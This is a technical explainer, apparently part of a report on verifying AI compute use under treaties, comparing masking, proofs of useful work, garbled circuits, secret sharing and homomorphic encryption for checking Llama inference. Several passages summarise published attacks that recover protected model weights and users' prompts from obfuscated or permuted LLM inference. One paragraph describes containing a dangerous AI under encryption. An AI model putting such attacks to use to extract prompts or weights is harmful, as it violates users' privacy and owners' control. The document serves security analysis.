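The choice of modulus also affects security. Computers naturally do arithmetic modulo a power of two, such as 2³², but then a random noise value is even half the time. A prover who looks only at whether each number is odd or even therefore sees half as much noise, and the same attack needs only about 2⁴⁸ guesses. Merbaum and colleagues avoid this by working modulo a prime.

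### Repeating the trick

The first term of the cost comes from multiplying by r, which is itself a random list. Braverman and Newman replace r with another mask of the same kind, L₂r₂ + s₂, where r₂ is shorter still. The mask becomes

v′ = L₁L₂r₂ + L₁s₂ + s₁

The products L₁L₂, AL₁ and AL₁L₂ are the same for every input, so the server can compute them at the start. After that, the verifier multiplies only by the very short r₂ and by lists that are mostly zeros. With lengths of 1,024 and 256, and enough noise at both levels to require 2¹⁰⁰ guesses, the verifier does 12.6 million multiplications. A third level reduces this only to about 12 million. The recursion helps more as matrices grow. Braverman and Newman prove that, under their assumption, the verifier's work grows as (m + n)n^ε.

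To hide the matrix too, the verifier gives each row of A′ the form of a mask:

A′ = HLᵀ + S

H is a secret random matrix with n₁ columns, S is mostly zeros, and Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns exchanged. Braverman and Newman call a matrix built this way trapdoored, because it looks random but someone who knows H and S can multiply by it quickly. The prover already has L and v + v′, so it can do part of the correction A′(v + v′) by multiplying them for the verifier, which adds about 6% to the prover's arithmetic. The verifier does 12.7 million multiplications for this correction, bringing the total for hiding both factors to about 30 million.

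| Method, for a matrix of width 8,192 | Verifier's multiplications per product | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No outsourcing | 67 million | none |
| Mask on the input, μ = 0.01 (easily broken) | 9.1 million | 7.4 times |
| Mask on the input, μ = 0.127 | 17 million | 4 times |
| The same security with two levels | 12.6 million | 5.3 times |
| One-level masks on the input and the matrix | 30 million | 2.3 times |

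These figures don't include the set-up. Computing AL takes as many multiplications as 512 plain products, so a verifier that did this itself would have to mask about 700 inputs before saving anything. If A is public, the prover can compute AL instead.

Vaikuntanathan and Zamir discovered trapdoored matrices independently at about the same time. Their recursive construction is very similar, but they use it to speed up algorithms that multiply by random matrices. According to Braverman and Newman, this construction would slightly reduce the server's work in their protocol and increase the client's.

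A different kind of trapdoored matrix could be much faster. *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields* (Braverman, Jain and Newman, 2026) studies a construction that Sotiraki proposed in 2016, which builds a matrix by repeatedly adding a random multiple of one row to another. Anyone who knows the steps can multiply a vector by the matrix by applying them to the vector. For example, adding three times the first entry of (13, 2) to the second gives (13, 41), and then adding twice the second entry to the first gives (95, 41). Together, these steps multiply the vector by the matrix with rows (7, 2) and (3, 1), but someone who sees only that matrix isn't told the steps.

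Braverman and colleagues conjecture that the matrix looks random after a number of steps proportional to n(log n)². For n = 8,192, that is about 665,000 steps if the constant is 1, with one multiplication per step. Making the matrix truly random would take around n² steps, which would remove the saving.

The evidence for the conjecture is a proof that any small set of entries, chosen in advance, soon becomes almost perfectly random. This rules out attacks that look only at those entries. However, the proof requires numbers from an enormous range. At this width, it needs a prime about ten billion bits long, while practical systems use about 31 bits.

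### What this means for Llama

Across all of Llama's weight matrices, with n₁ chosen for each, masking the inputs reduces the verifier's work from 68 billion multiplications per token to about 14 billion. The verifier still does about a fifth of the arithmetic of running the model, and it needs a copy of the weights to compute As. This would be reasonable for a company that owns one trusted GPU and wants to rent four more, but treaty inspectors would want to do far less computation.

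When the weights are public, Braverman and Newman suggest a shortcut that removes the first term of the cost. The mask becomes v′ = Ps, where P is a public random matrix and s is mostly zeros, and the correction is (AP)s, with AP computed in advance. A square P would be insecure, although they describe P as square.

A random square matrix modulo a large prime almost always has an inverse, so the prover can undo the multiplication. Suppose P has rows (1, 2) and (3, 7) and s is (0, 5). The mask Ps is (10, 35). The inverse of P has rows (7, −2) and (−3, 1), and multiplying it by the mask gives (0, 5) again. At full size, the prover would recover a list consisting mostly of zeros, which a truly random mask would almost never produce.

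The square matrix is probably a slip, because the formal assumption earlier in the paper uses a P that turns a longer list into a shorter one. Many different lists then give the same mask, and finding one that is mostly zeros is believed to be hard. Merbaum and colleagues use a wide matrix of this kind. By their rule, s needs about 128 non-zero entries for a random P twice as wide as it is tall, 2¹⁰⁰ security and a width of 8,192. The verifier then does about 2.1 million multiplications per product, a 32-fold saving, or about 1.4 billion per token for all of Llama.

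In exchange, the verifier needs more storage. AP has twice as many entries as A, and each takes about four bytes instead of one, so the precomputed matrices for Llama would fill about 550 GB. Merbaum and colleagues call storage a key bottleneck of their approach.

The link between the parties is also too slow. The verifier has to remove each mask before the next non-linear step, so every layer's inputs and outputs cross the link. For Llama, that is about 11 million numbers per token, or 44 MB at four bytes each, but the note's link to the auditor carries only about 4 MB in the 42 milliseconds allowed.

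A trusted GPU beside the prover's machines would avoid the slow link. Merbaum and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about Llama's size, on H200 GPUs with a fast direct connection. The trusted side's work took 19 to 27 milliseconds per generated token, not counting the time to prepare masks in advance. A treaty verifier would then have to keep a trusted GPU secure inside the prover's data centre, which the note's software-only approach was meant to avoid.

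### Masked weights as useful filler

Masking only the inputs contributes nothing to exclusivity, because the prover can still delete Llama's public weights and download them again later.

Masked weights are more promising. The masked weights A + A′ look random, so the prover should be unable to compress them, yet the prover needs them to do the agreed computation. Encrypted memory in the general scheme has the same two properties, but the prover can compute on it only by running an obfuscated program, whereas masked weights require only an ordinary matrix product.

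It doesn't matter that Llama's weights are public, because a prover who subtracts A from A + A′ gets A′, which also looks random. Someone who knew H and S could store A′ in about a fifth of the space, but under the LPN assumption, the prover cannot find H and S, or any other short description that would let it distinguish A′ from a random matrix. The prover also cannot download A′ again, because only the verifier has the secrets that generate it.

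The masked products could also serve as audits, like the dot products in the idle check from *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, because each one depends on every entry of A + A′. If the prover has deleted 1% of the rows, it has to guess 1% of the answers, and a verifier who checks the results will notice.

This argument is an inference from how the masks work. No source uses it to prove exclusivity, and Braverman and Newman do not discuss it. They prove that the prover cannot tell one set of private inputs from another. A proof of exclusivity would have to show that a prover that answers correctly and on time must have kept most of its memory full. Like the idle check, the proof would also need deadlines strict enough to stop the prover from moving the weights to disk.

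Even with such a proof, masked weights would have trouble meeting the note's limits. To recover the exact product of 8-bit weights and 8-bit inputs, the parties need a modulus larger than any possible result. A sum of 8,192 such products can take about 29 bits, so each masked weight occupies about four bytes. The note allows memory to double, but Llama's masked weights would fill 280 GB, twice the size of the 16-bit model and four times that of the 8-bit one. Sending them over the note's link would take about 47 minutes, though this happens only once.

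The prover would also have to do more arithmetic. A GPU that multiplies 8-bit numbers would have to split each masked weight and each masked input into four pieces, which turns one multiplication into as many as sixteen. When a GPU serves a single user, most of its arithmetic units are idle, so some of this extra work would take no extra time. On a busy server, the extra work could push the running time past the note's limit.

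Masks also don't stop a prover with its memory full of masked weights from using idle arithmetic units for any computation that fits in the remaining memory. The note's definition permits this.

### Proofs of useful work

Random noise can also provide evidence about arithmetic instead of memory. In a proof of work, a computer shows that it has done a certain amount of computation. In Bitcoin's version, the computer must find a number whose hash begins with enough zeros, which it can do only by trying many numbers. This search secures the currency but has no other use.

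Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, aim to get the same kind of proof from matrix products that someone needs anyway. To multiply n by n matrices A and B, the prover does the following:

1. It hashes a fresh public seed together with A and B, and uses the result to generate two noise matrices, E and F.
2. It multiplies A + E by B + F.
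3. It hashes the computation. If the hash falls below a threshold, the prover has a winning ticket, as in a lottery.
4. It subtracts AF + E(B + F), which leaves AB.

The noise stops the prover from preparing answers before it knows the seed. But if E and F were completely random, the last step would take two more full products. An honest prover would compute three products for each ticket, while a cheat who didn't want AB could skip the last step and compute only one.

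Komargodski and colleagues therefore use low-rank noise. E and F are each the product of a tall matrix with r columns and a wide matrix with r rows, where r is much smaller than n. To multiply by E, the prover multiplies by its two thin factors in turn, and each multiplication takes r/n as much work as a full product. With n = 8,192 and r = 64, r/n is less than 1%. The total overhead in the prover's time is a factor of 1 + o(1), which approaches 1 as the matrices grow.

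Low-rank noise gives the prover a new way to cheat: choosing all-zero matrices for A and B leaves only the product EF, which is quick to compute from the thin factors. To prevent this, the protocol has the prover hash the running totals, called the transcript, instead of the final result. For example, the first neuron in the two-neuron layer computes 2·3 − 1·1, so its running totals are 6 and then 5, and both go into the hash. In the real protocol, each running total is an r by r block, and there are about two million blocks when n = 8,192 and r = 64.

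Each running total adds the product of two blocks of the same size, one from A + E and one from B + F, to the previous total. The noise makes each block look completely random on its own, even if A and B are zero, so computing one such product takes as long as multiplying two random matrices of that size. But the blocks are related because they all come from the same thin factors, and a cheat might exploit this to compute the products together more quickly. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no one can do so, because using the relations would mean solving systems of linear equations that they believe take as long as the multiplication itself.

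The formal conjecture is also weaker than a practical system needs. When r is small enough, it is only that computing the transcript takes time proportional to n³/r, which is about how long it takes to write the transcript down. An honest prover uses the ordinary method, which takes time proportional to n³. With r = 64, the conjecture would still hold if someone found a method up to 64 times faster. The known methods that approach this speed are impractical for matrices of realistic size, and the protocol depends on their staying impractical.

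*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski and Weinstein, 2026), a later version with the same title, measured the overhead on matrices with the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B's layers. With r = 64 and 32,768 tokens at once, the protocol took between 7.8% and 24.7% longer than NVIDIA's standard 8-bit routine for three of the four products in a layer, and 30.1% longer for the fourth. In total, the four products took the prover about 1.15 times as long as with the standard routine, well within the note's limit.

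The overhead would be higher for small batches. The noise depends on the inputs, so the prover must generate F and multiply E by the noisy weights again for every batch. Each of these operations takes as much arithmetic as processing 64 tokens. Together they add a negligible amount to a batch of 32,768 tokens, but they double the arithmetic for a batch of 128 and add more than a hundred times the original amount for a single user. The protocol works with integers, and extending it to the floating-point numbers that many models use is an open problem.

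For a treaty, the main weakness is that the prover chooses the matrices. Komargodski and Weinstein intend the protocol for anyone with matrices to multiply, including companies training AI models, so a secret training run would earn tickets just as inference does. The tickets show roughly how much multiplication the prover did, but multiplying matrices of zeros earns as many tickets as doing the same amount of multiplication when running Llama.

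The verifier could require the prover to reveal the matrices behind each winning ticket, and accept only tickets whose matrices contain Llama's weights. But the prover could then do its training outside the protocol and submit no tickets for it. To detect this, the verifier would have to know how many tickets the GPU could earn at full speed and require nearly that many. None of these papers proposes such a rule, and it would penalise an honest prover whose GPU spends much of its time waiting for memory or for users.

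*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* also uses large matrix products to put a measurable load on a GPU, but only to measure use, not as a protocol for enforcing compliance.

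## Computing ReLUs on masked values

An additive mask works for a matrix product because the correction depends only on the mask. After a ReLU, the correction also depends on the hidden value. Suppose the verifier adds the mask 6 to a value z, and the prover applies ReLU to the sum:

| Hidden value z | Masked value z + 6 | ReLU of the masked value | Correct answer | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
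| 5 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| −1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| −4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −10 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The verifier could subtract 6 from the masked value and apply ReLU itself, but then it would not need the prover to compute the ReLU.

Secure masks cause a worse problem, because masked values can wrap around. Suppose the parties work modulo 100 and let 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. Adding the mask 58 to 5 gives 63, which the prover reads as −37, so the ReLU replaces it with 0. No correction can recover the 5 from that 0. With a random mask, about half of all values are replaced with 0 in this way.

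### Masks that pass through a ReLU

The verifier can mask values with a secret matrix before a ReLU if another matrix can undo its effect afterwards. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that the only invertible matrices with this property are those that reorder the entries and multiply each by a positive number.

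For example, the verifier can mask (5, −1) by multiplying the entries by 2 and 3 and swapping them, which gives (−3, 10). The prover applies ReLU and returns (0, 10). The verifier swaps the entries back and divides by 2 and 3 to get (5, 0), which is correct. This fails if the mask mixes the entries. If the verifier replaces the first entry with the sum of both, the prover gets (4, −1) and returns (4, 0), and subtracting the second entry from the first gives 4 instead of 5.

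Some other activation functions restrict masking even more than ReLUs do. Godfrey and colleagues find that only reordering works for the logistic curve. Llama's activation function multiplies its input by a logistic curve, so rescaling fails there too. A verifier who wanted to rescale would first need a version of Llama retrained with ReLUs.

These masks hide very little. The prover still sees how many values are positive, and how each neuron's value changes from one token to the next, up to a constant factor. Llama's weights are public, and each disguised neuron has the same weights as a public one, up to a positive factor. The prover can therefore recover the neurons' original order by matching weights, without searching the astronomical number of possible orders in a feed-forward block with 28,672 neurons.

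Reordered weights are useless as filler for the same reason. Recording the order takes about 15 bits per neuron, or 4 MB for all 80 layers, and the scaling factors take another 9 MB. A prover who keeps those 13 MB can delete 56 GB of feed-forward weights and rebuild them later from a public copy.

### What attackers recovered from disguised models

Most published attacks concern a harder case, in which a company secretly fine-tunes a public model and installs it on customers' devices. A trusted processor does the steps that need little computation, and an untrusted GPU multiplies by disguised weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the attacker can't match them exactly.

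Wang, Dong and colleagues showed in *Game of Arrows* that approximate matching is enough to attack five such schemes. Fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a neuron's list of weights, and rescaling and reordering don't change it at all, so the attacker pairs each disguised list with the public list closest to it in direction. As a defence, the paper proposed ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret list to each neuron's weights.

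Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) by removing the shared list. Suppose the list is (1, 1), and the scheme adds five times the list to the weights (2, −1) and twice the list to (1, −4). The prover sees (7, 4) and (3, −2). Subtracting the second entry from the first gives 3 and 5, the same differences as in the original weights. The attack recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden matches across six combinations of model and task, without querying the protected model. ArrowCloak's designers had argued that breaking it was as hard as solving LWE, but they only rewrote their problem to look like LWE. To prove the claim, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE.

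Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked a combination of reordering, rescaling, a sparse mask and a low-rank mask in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. Their reconstructed models averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for someone who has the secret weights and 62.5% for someone who fine-tunes the public model without seeing even the disguised weights. Changing most of the secrets regularly did not help, because the attack works by comparing several disguised copies.

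Braverman and Newman's masks for weights are also the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one, but these attacks do not carry over directly. The masks in the previous section had rank 512 and changed about 13% of the entries, while Zhou and colleagues illustrate their attack with rank 2 and a mask that changes only a small fraction. Rank alone is not enough protection, since Liu and colleagues still recovered 99.98% of the matches at rank 512 in a model of width 768, although the reconstructed model agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs. The more important difference is that Braverman and Newman's scheme uses arithmetic modulo a prime. The broken schemes use ordinary numbers, so an attacker can fit lines and planes to them. Modular arithmetic prevents this because the numbers wrap around. Without this wraparound, even LWE is easy to solve by least squares under mild conditions.

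Reordering also fails to protect the values that pass through the network. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover a user's prompt from the values at a single layer. The attacker runs the public model on every possible first token, keeps the one whose values match those observed, then does the same for the second token, and so on. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a 50-token prompt takes at most 6.4 million trials instead of 128,000⁵⁰. Using a model to suggest likely tokens reduces this to about 100 trials per position, and the attack takes around two minutes. It recovered at least 99.7% of 1,000 prompts exactly at every layer tested. An extended version worked almost as well on reordered values and broke three proposed privacy schemes.

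A prover who chooses the input can make most of a shuffle's possible orders irrelevant, although designers of such schemes often point to how many there are. KV-Cloak shuffles blocks of the key-value cache and hides them under secret matrices that it reuses. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack using prompts that repeat one token, so that shuffling a block changes only the position of a marker row. For a block of 16 tokens, this reduces 21 trillion possible orders to 16 distinguishable results. The attacker compares these results to find the secret matrices and can then undo them for other users' blocks. On GPUs, the attack recovered every token in the test prompts, though not their order.

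### Returning the values to the verifier

The verifier can avoid these weak masks by computing the ReLUs itself, as in the previous section. A version of Llama retrained with ReLUs would have about 2.3 million of them per token in its feed-forward blocks. At four bytes each, that is 9.2 MB in each direction, or 92 milliseconds over the 0.1 GB/s link in *Notes on software based compute usage verification*. The next layer can't start until its inputs arrive, so a single user waits 184 milliseconds per token for transfers alone.

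By the note's rounded figures, one pass over 70 GB of weights takes about 22 milliseconds, so its twofold limit allows about 44 milliseconds. One pass can serve many users at once, but each token needs its own transfers. On a busy server, the arithmetic takes about 1.4 milliseconds per token at the note's rate. The transfers take about 66 times as long, even if the link carries data in both directions at once.

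Attention would add much more, because returning its 21 million exponentials per token, at a context of 4,096 tokens, would take another 84 MB and 0.84 seconds each way. The verifier could instead collect each token's queries, keys and values (the lists that attention compares and combines) and do the whole attention step itself. That would take only about 6 MB per token in total, but the verifier must then store a key-value cache of about 0.67 GB for each conversation and do 5.4 billion multiplications per token.

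A faster link would help, but each token also needs at least 80 round trips, one per layer. At one millisecond each, the delays alone would exceed the limit, so the verifier would again need a trusted machine beside the GPU.

Even then, moving data and recovering the true results can take most of the time. Zhou and colleagues timed a trusted processor and a GPU running one block of a small language model, with ArrowCloak protecting the weights. The block took 923 milliseconds, of which the GPU's computation took 6, transfers took 390, and recovering the true results on the trusted processor took 461. Their prototype used Python and ordinary network sockets, so a better implementation would be faster.

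Waiting also weakens exclusivity. If the GPU computes for 22 milliseconds and then waits for 184, its arithmetic units are free almost 90% of the time to do any other work that fits in the remaining memory.

### Garbled circuits

A garbled circuit is a single-use obfuscated program, so the prover can use one to compute the ReLUs without asking the verifier for help at every layer. The verifier gives each wire in a logic circuit two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. Then, for each possible pair of inputs to a gate, it encrypts the label of the correct output under the labels of those two inputs.

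Here is a toy AND gate, in which encrypting means adding both input labels modulo 100. The labels are 17 and 42 for x, 63 and 28 for y, and 90 and 55 for the output:

| x | y | Output | Table entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (17) | 0 (63) | 0 (90) | 70 |
| 0 (17) | 1 (28) | 0 (90) | 35 |
| 1 (42) | 0 (63) | 0 (90) | 95 |
| 1 (42) | 1 (28) | 1 (55) | 25 |

The prover receives only the last column, in shuffled order, with a hint about which entry to open. If it holds the labels 42 and 28, it opens the entry 25 and subtracts both labels to get 55. The prover can use 55 at the next gate, but it doesn't know that 55 means 1. Real schemes use 128-bit labels and a proper cipher instead of addition, which would reveal how the entries are related.

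The table is safe for only one run. If x were 0 in a second run, the prover would have both labels for x, 17 and 42, and could open another entry. After enough runs, it could evaluate the circuit on any input and work out the masks inside, so the verifier has to prepare new labels and tables for every ReLU of every token.

The circuit for one ReLU subtracts the old mask, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds a new mask. For 32-bit numbers, this takes about 95 AND gates. With standard optimisations, each AND gate takes 32 bytes and XOR gates take none, so one ReLU needs about 3 KB. The linear masks are secure only if the arithmetic is modulo a prime, which would more than double that size. The prover also needs labels for the bits of its own masked number, which it gets by oblivious transfer, a protocol that gives it one label from each pair without revealing to the verifier which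 one it chose.

At 3 KB per ReLU, the feed-forward blocks need about 7 GB of tables per token, which take 70 seconds to send. The verifier can send the tables in advance because they don't depend on the prompt, but every token needs a new set. The 1,000 GB disk in the note's model would hold enough for about 140 tokens.

Garbling also makes more work for the verifier, because computing a ReLU takes one comparison, whereas garbling it takes hundreds of cipher operations. A verifier would choose this method only to avoid being involved at every layer. Unused tables would make good filler, since they look random and the prover needs them later. But each token would use up 7 GB of tables, and the link would take 70 seconds to refill that space.

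### Function secret sharing

Other methods split the computation between two machines so that neither can read the data. In secret sharing, each machine holds a random-looking part of every value. For example, 61 and 44 are shares of 5 because they add up to 5 modulo 100. To multiply by a public weight of 2, each machine doubles its own share modulo 100, giving 22 and 88, which add up to 10. The machines can't compute ReLU by working separately like this, because neither share alone shows whether the original value is positive.

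Function secret sharing solves this by splitting the ReLU itself. A dealer, who could be the verifier, chooses a secret mask and gives each machine half of a table of answers. In this example, the parties work modulo 10, the digits 5 to 9 stand for −5 to −1, and the mask is 6:

| Masked value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine's table | 3 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
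| Second machine's table | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |

If the hidden value is 2, both machines see the masked value 8. One looks up 0 and the other looks up 2, which are shares of the correct answer, 2. If the hidden value is −1, they see 5 and look up 2 and 8, which are shares of 0. Each table looks random by itself, but anyone with both can add them and find the mask, so the method is secure only if the machines do not collude.

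A full table for 32-bit values would have 4 billion entries. Function secret sharing compresses it into a key of roughly half a kilobyte, from which a machine can compute any single entry. Like the masks for matrix products, each key works for only one value, so the feed-forward ReLUs would use at least 1.2 GB of keys per token on each machine. The two machines also have to exchange shares of each masked value. This takes 9.2 MB each way, the same as returning the values to the verifier, but the exchange can use a fast local link.

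| Method | Data for one token's feed-forward ReLUs | Time at 0.1 GB/s | Needs a second machine that does not collude with the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return values to the verifier | 18.4 MB | 0.18 seconds | No, the verifier computes the ReLUs |
| Garbled circuits | 7 GB | 70 seconds | No, the verifier prepares the tables |
| Function secret sharing | At least 1.2 GB of keys per machine | At least 12 seconds per machine | Yes |

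*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for SIGMA, a system of this kind designed for GPUs. One pass of Llama-2-7B over 131 tokens took 22.1 seconds on A100-class hardware. Plain inference would take around 10 milliseconds, so SIGMA takes about 2,000 times as long, and it uses two machines.

They report almost the same time, 22.2 seconds, for a slow wide-area network with delays of 60 milliseconds. That is hard to believe if it includes the messages between the two machines, since even one exchange per layer would add about two seconds over 32 layers. The 0.1-second difference is roughly the time needed to send the user's encrypted input, about 70 KB, so the figure probably counts only that transfer as network time. Two-party inference over a real wide-area network would be slower.

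Some two-party schemes save time by showing one machine reordered values, and those are the schemes that Thomas and colleagues broke.

### Verifying inference through private computation

Pal and colleagues timed SIGMA because they wanted to use privacy to check correctness. If the prover can't see the prompt, the user can hide test tokens in it. The user inserts three of these at random positions and sets the attention step so that they don't interact with the real prompt. A trusted party has already computed the right outputs for many such triples. The prover doesn't know which outputs the user will check, so it has to run the agreed model on every token.

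The test distinguishes models very well. Rerunning the same model with different batch sizes changed its outputs on the test tokens by at most 10.9 in total. A single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471, and rounding the weights to 8 bits changed them by at least 3,499.

But the prover can skip some tokens. If it leaves out one of the 131, there is a 98% chance that the skipped token is not one of the three test tokens, and if it processes a random half, it passes about one time in eight. A second protocol therefore adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the real tokens, and the user checks that a small trained predictor can identify the pattern from the outputs. A prover that has to guess the pattern succeeds 1% of the time.

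With this second protocol, SIGMA takes 22.1 seconds, compared with 369.7 seconds for zkLLM, which produces a cryptographic proof of the same computation. Checking the result takes 0.17 seconds with SIGMA and 1.24 seconds with zkLLM. Solberg's newer proof system is about thirty times faster than SIGMA after adjusting for the number of tokens and weights, although the hardware and sequence lengths differ.

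The guarantees are also weaker than a proof's. In tests on only one model, Llama-3.2-1B, the predictor was right about 99% of the time. If its errors at different tokens were independent, an honest prover with a 128-token prompt would fail 72% of the time, because the user requires every token to match. The errors probably cluster, since every token in a prompt gets the same noise pattern, but the note requires that the verifier never report an honest prover.

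Using one pattern throughout may also help a dishonest prover. Under homomorphic encryption, for example, the prover could skip a position and fill it with a copy of another token's encrypted output, which would have the right pattern. The user would need another check to catch this.

With two-party computation, the method fails if the two machines collude, because they can combine their shares, find the test tokens and answer only those. Pal and colleagues find that it still works if both machines are dishonest but do not share information. Under a treaty, a prover who owned both machines could combine the shares, so the verifier or some independent party would have to run one of them. That machine would have to do about as much computation as the prover's. In the same time, it could instead run the plain model about 2,000 times and check the prover's answers directly.

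## Running the network on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, the prover can compute a whole network on data it cannot read, without a second machine and without returning values to the verifier at every layer. Homomorphic encryption would replace the obfuscated step in the note's scheme. The prover would still work on encrypted memory, but with public operations, so no program on its machine would contain the secret key. However, the prover could then apply any function to the data, not just the agreed step that the obfuscated program carries out. The results would also stay encrypted until the key holder decrypted them.

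### What the key holder has to check

A toy version shows why the key holder can't just decrypt whatever the prover sends. The key is the secret number 7. To encrypt x, the key holder picks a random number a and publishes the pair (a, b), where b = 7a + x modulo 100. With a = 20, the number 3 becomes (20, 43). To decrypt, the key holder computes b − 7a = 43 − 140 = −97, which is 3 modulo 100. Real schemes use long polynomials instead of single numbers and add a small error to b. Without the error, anyone who knew the x behind one published pair could work out the key.

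Suppose the prover submits the pair (1, 0), which did not come from any computation. Decrypting it gives 0 − 7 = −7, so a prover who sees the result learns the key. The same trick works on real schemes. The prover could also submit the encrypted prompt in place of the answer and read the prompt once the key holder decrypts it. So the key holder should release a decrypted result only if the prover has proved that it applied the agreed function to the agreed input.

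Published systems mostly avoid the problem by assuming an honest server. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) states that homomorphic encryption does not by itself guarantee a correct result, and leaves servers that return wrong answers out of scope. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), the server never sees a decrypted result, which prevents key theft but not wrong answers.

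Since 2010, AI safety researchers have discussed a related way to contain a dangerous AI. The operator runs the AI itself under encryption, by treating its code as encrypted data for an interpreter. Nobody can read the AI's output without the key, so it can't manipulate anyone, and the key holder decrypts the output only if it passes a safety check. Here the operator is trusted and the encrypted program is the threat. A treaty verifier has the opposite problem, because Llama is public and presumed harmless, but the operator may cheat.

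### Multiplying encrypted numbers by public weights

Matrix products suit homomorphic encryption well. Take the two-neuron layer from the first section, with weights (2, −1) and (1, −4) and input (3, 1). With a = (20, 45), the encrypted input has b = (43, 16). The prover multiplies both lists by the weight matrix, modulo 100:

- a becomes (95, 40)
- b becomes (70, 79)

The key holder computes 70 − 7·95 = −595 and 79 − 7·40 = −201, which are 5 and −1 modulo 100. This is the correct product, and the prover had to compute only two ordinary matrix products.

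*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-scale method of this kind, which reduces a wide encrypted product to a few ordinary ones. It is most efficient when it processes many tokens together, as in a long prompt. Even then, the numbers in a and b are much longer than 8 bits. With a 60-bit modulus, each would split into about eight 8-bit pieces, so the two products would take around 16 times as much arithmetic as a plain 8-bit product. That alone would exceed the note's limit on a busy server.

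Fan and colleagues themselves use another method, which works on whole lists. In CKKS, the encryption scheme behind all the language-model systems in this section, one ciphertext holds a list of up to 32,768 numbers. The server can add or multiply two lists entry by entry and can rotate a list. To multiply by a matrix, it multiplies each diagonal of the matrix by a rotated copy of the input and adds the results. For the same layer, the diagonals are (2, −4) and (−1, 1), so the server computes

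(2, −4)·(3, 1) + (−1, 1)·(1, 3) = (6, −4) + (−1, 3) = (5, −1).

The weights are public, but the server still has to convert them into the same polynomial form as the ciphertexts. When Fan and colleagues adapted an earlier system to Llama 3 8B, this conversion took 30 of the 41 seconds needed for one layer's multiplications by weights. They reduced the total to 5.3 seconds by reusing converted weights and rearranging the data.

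### Replacing ReLU with a polynomial

CKKS offers only addition, multiplication and rotation, so the prover has to approximate ReLU with a polynomial. For inputs between −8 and 8, the best quadratic is

q(x) = x²/16 + x/2 + 1/2

| Input | ReLU | q(x) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.56 | −0.44 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 35.5 | 15.5 |
| −20 | 0 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

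With output weights 1 and 2, the small network now gives 4.69 instead of 5. Within the range, the polynomial differs from ReLU by at most 0.5. Higher degrees reduce this error slowly, because ReLU has a sharp corner at zero and polynomials are smooth. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the degree, so an error of 0.01 on the same range requires a degree of about 110, and an error of 1/4096 requires about 4,600. Composing several low-degree polynomials reduces the number of multiplications, but the corner is still hard to approximate.

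Llama's activation function is a smooth curve, without the corner that ReLU has. Over the input ranges they measured, Fan and colleagues approximated it with an error of 1/4096 using polynomials with an average degree of only 64 per layer. They reduced the average to 23 by allowing larger errors where the model tolerated them. Replacing this function with ReLU, as the note's restriction would require, would therefore make encrypted inference harder.

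Outside the intended range, the error grows quickly, and the next layer's polynomial makes it worse. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) tested the usual practice of choosing ranges from sample data. When a network designed for one set of handwritten digits received digits from another, 5.18% of the unaltered images produced values outside a range. In a larger image network, slight rotations and noise pushed 46.7% of images out of range. In the out-of-range cases they checked under encryption, the output was unusable.

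An honest prover would return nonsense for such an input, and the verifier might report the prover for cheating. Kern and colleagues prevent this by computing ranges that provably cover every permitted input, which lowers accuracy by about two percentage points in the larger network. Their networks are far smaller than Llama. Fan and colleagues instead add a 20% margin to the ranges they observe, which makes overflows less likely but does not rule them out.

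Some other encryption schemes avoid the approximation by looking up an encrypted number in a table, which gives exact ReLUs for numbers of limited precision. But each lookup handles one number, whereas a CKKS multiplication handles thousands. If each lookup took a millisecond, the 2.3 million activations in Llama's feed-forward blocks would take 38 minutes per token unless the prover ran many lookups at once. Kanpak and Unat mention a recent system, ROSETTA, that chooses between the two approaches for each operation.

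### Refreshing ciphertexts

Each multiplication in CKKS uses up part of the modulus, so a ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row. Bootstrapping restores most of this allowance. The server runs the decryption formula under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, and gets a new ciphertext for the same numbers. This also assumes that it is safe to publish the key encrypted under itself.

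After each refresh, called bootstrapping, Kanpak and Unat's ciphertexts allow 13 multiplications in a row. A matrix product can use just one of these, while the degree-47 polynomial they use for one activation function needs at least six. So the non-linear steps cause most of the bootstrapping, although the matrix products between them also use up some of the 13 multiplications.

Kanpak and Unat report that one refresh takes 368 milliseconds on an H100 GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 18.8 milliseconds on the same type of GPU, but with different settings.

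### Memory on the prover's machine

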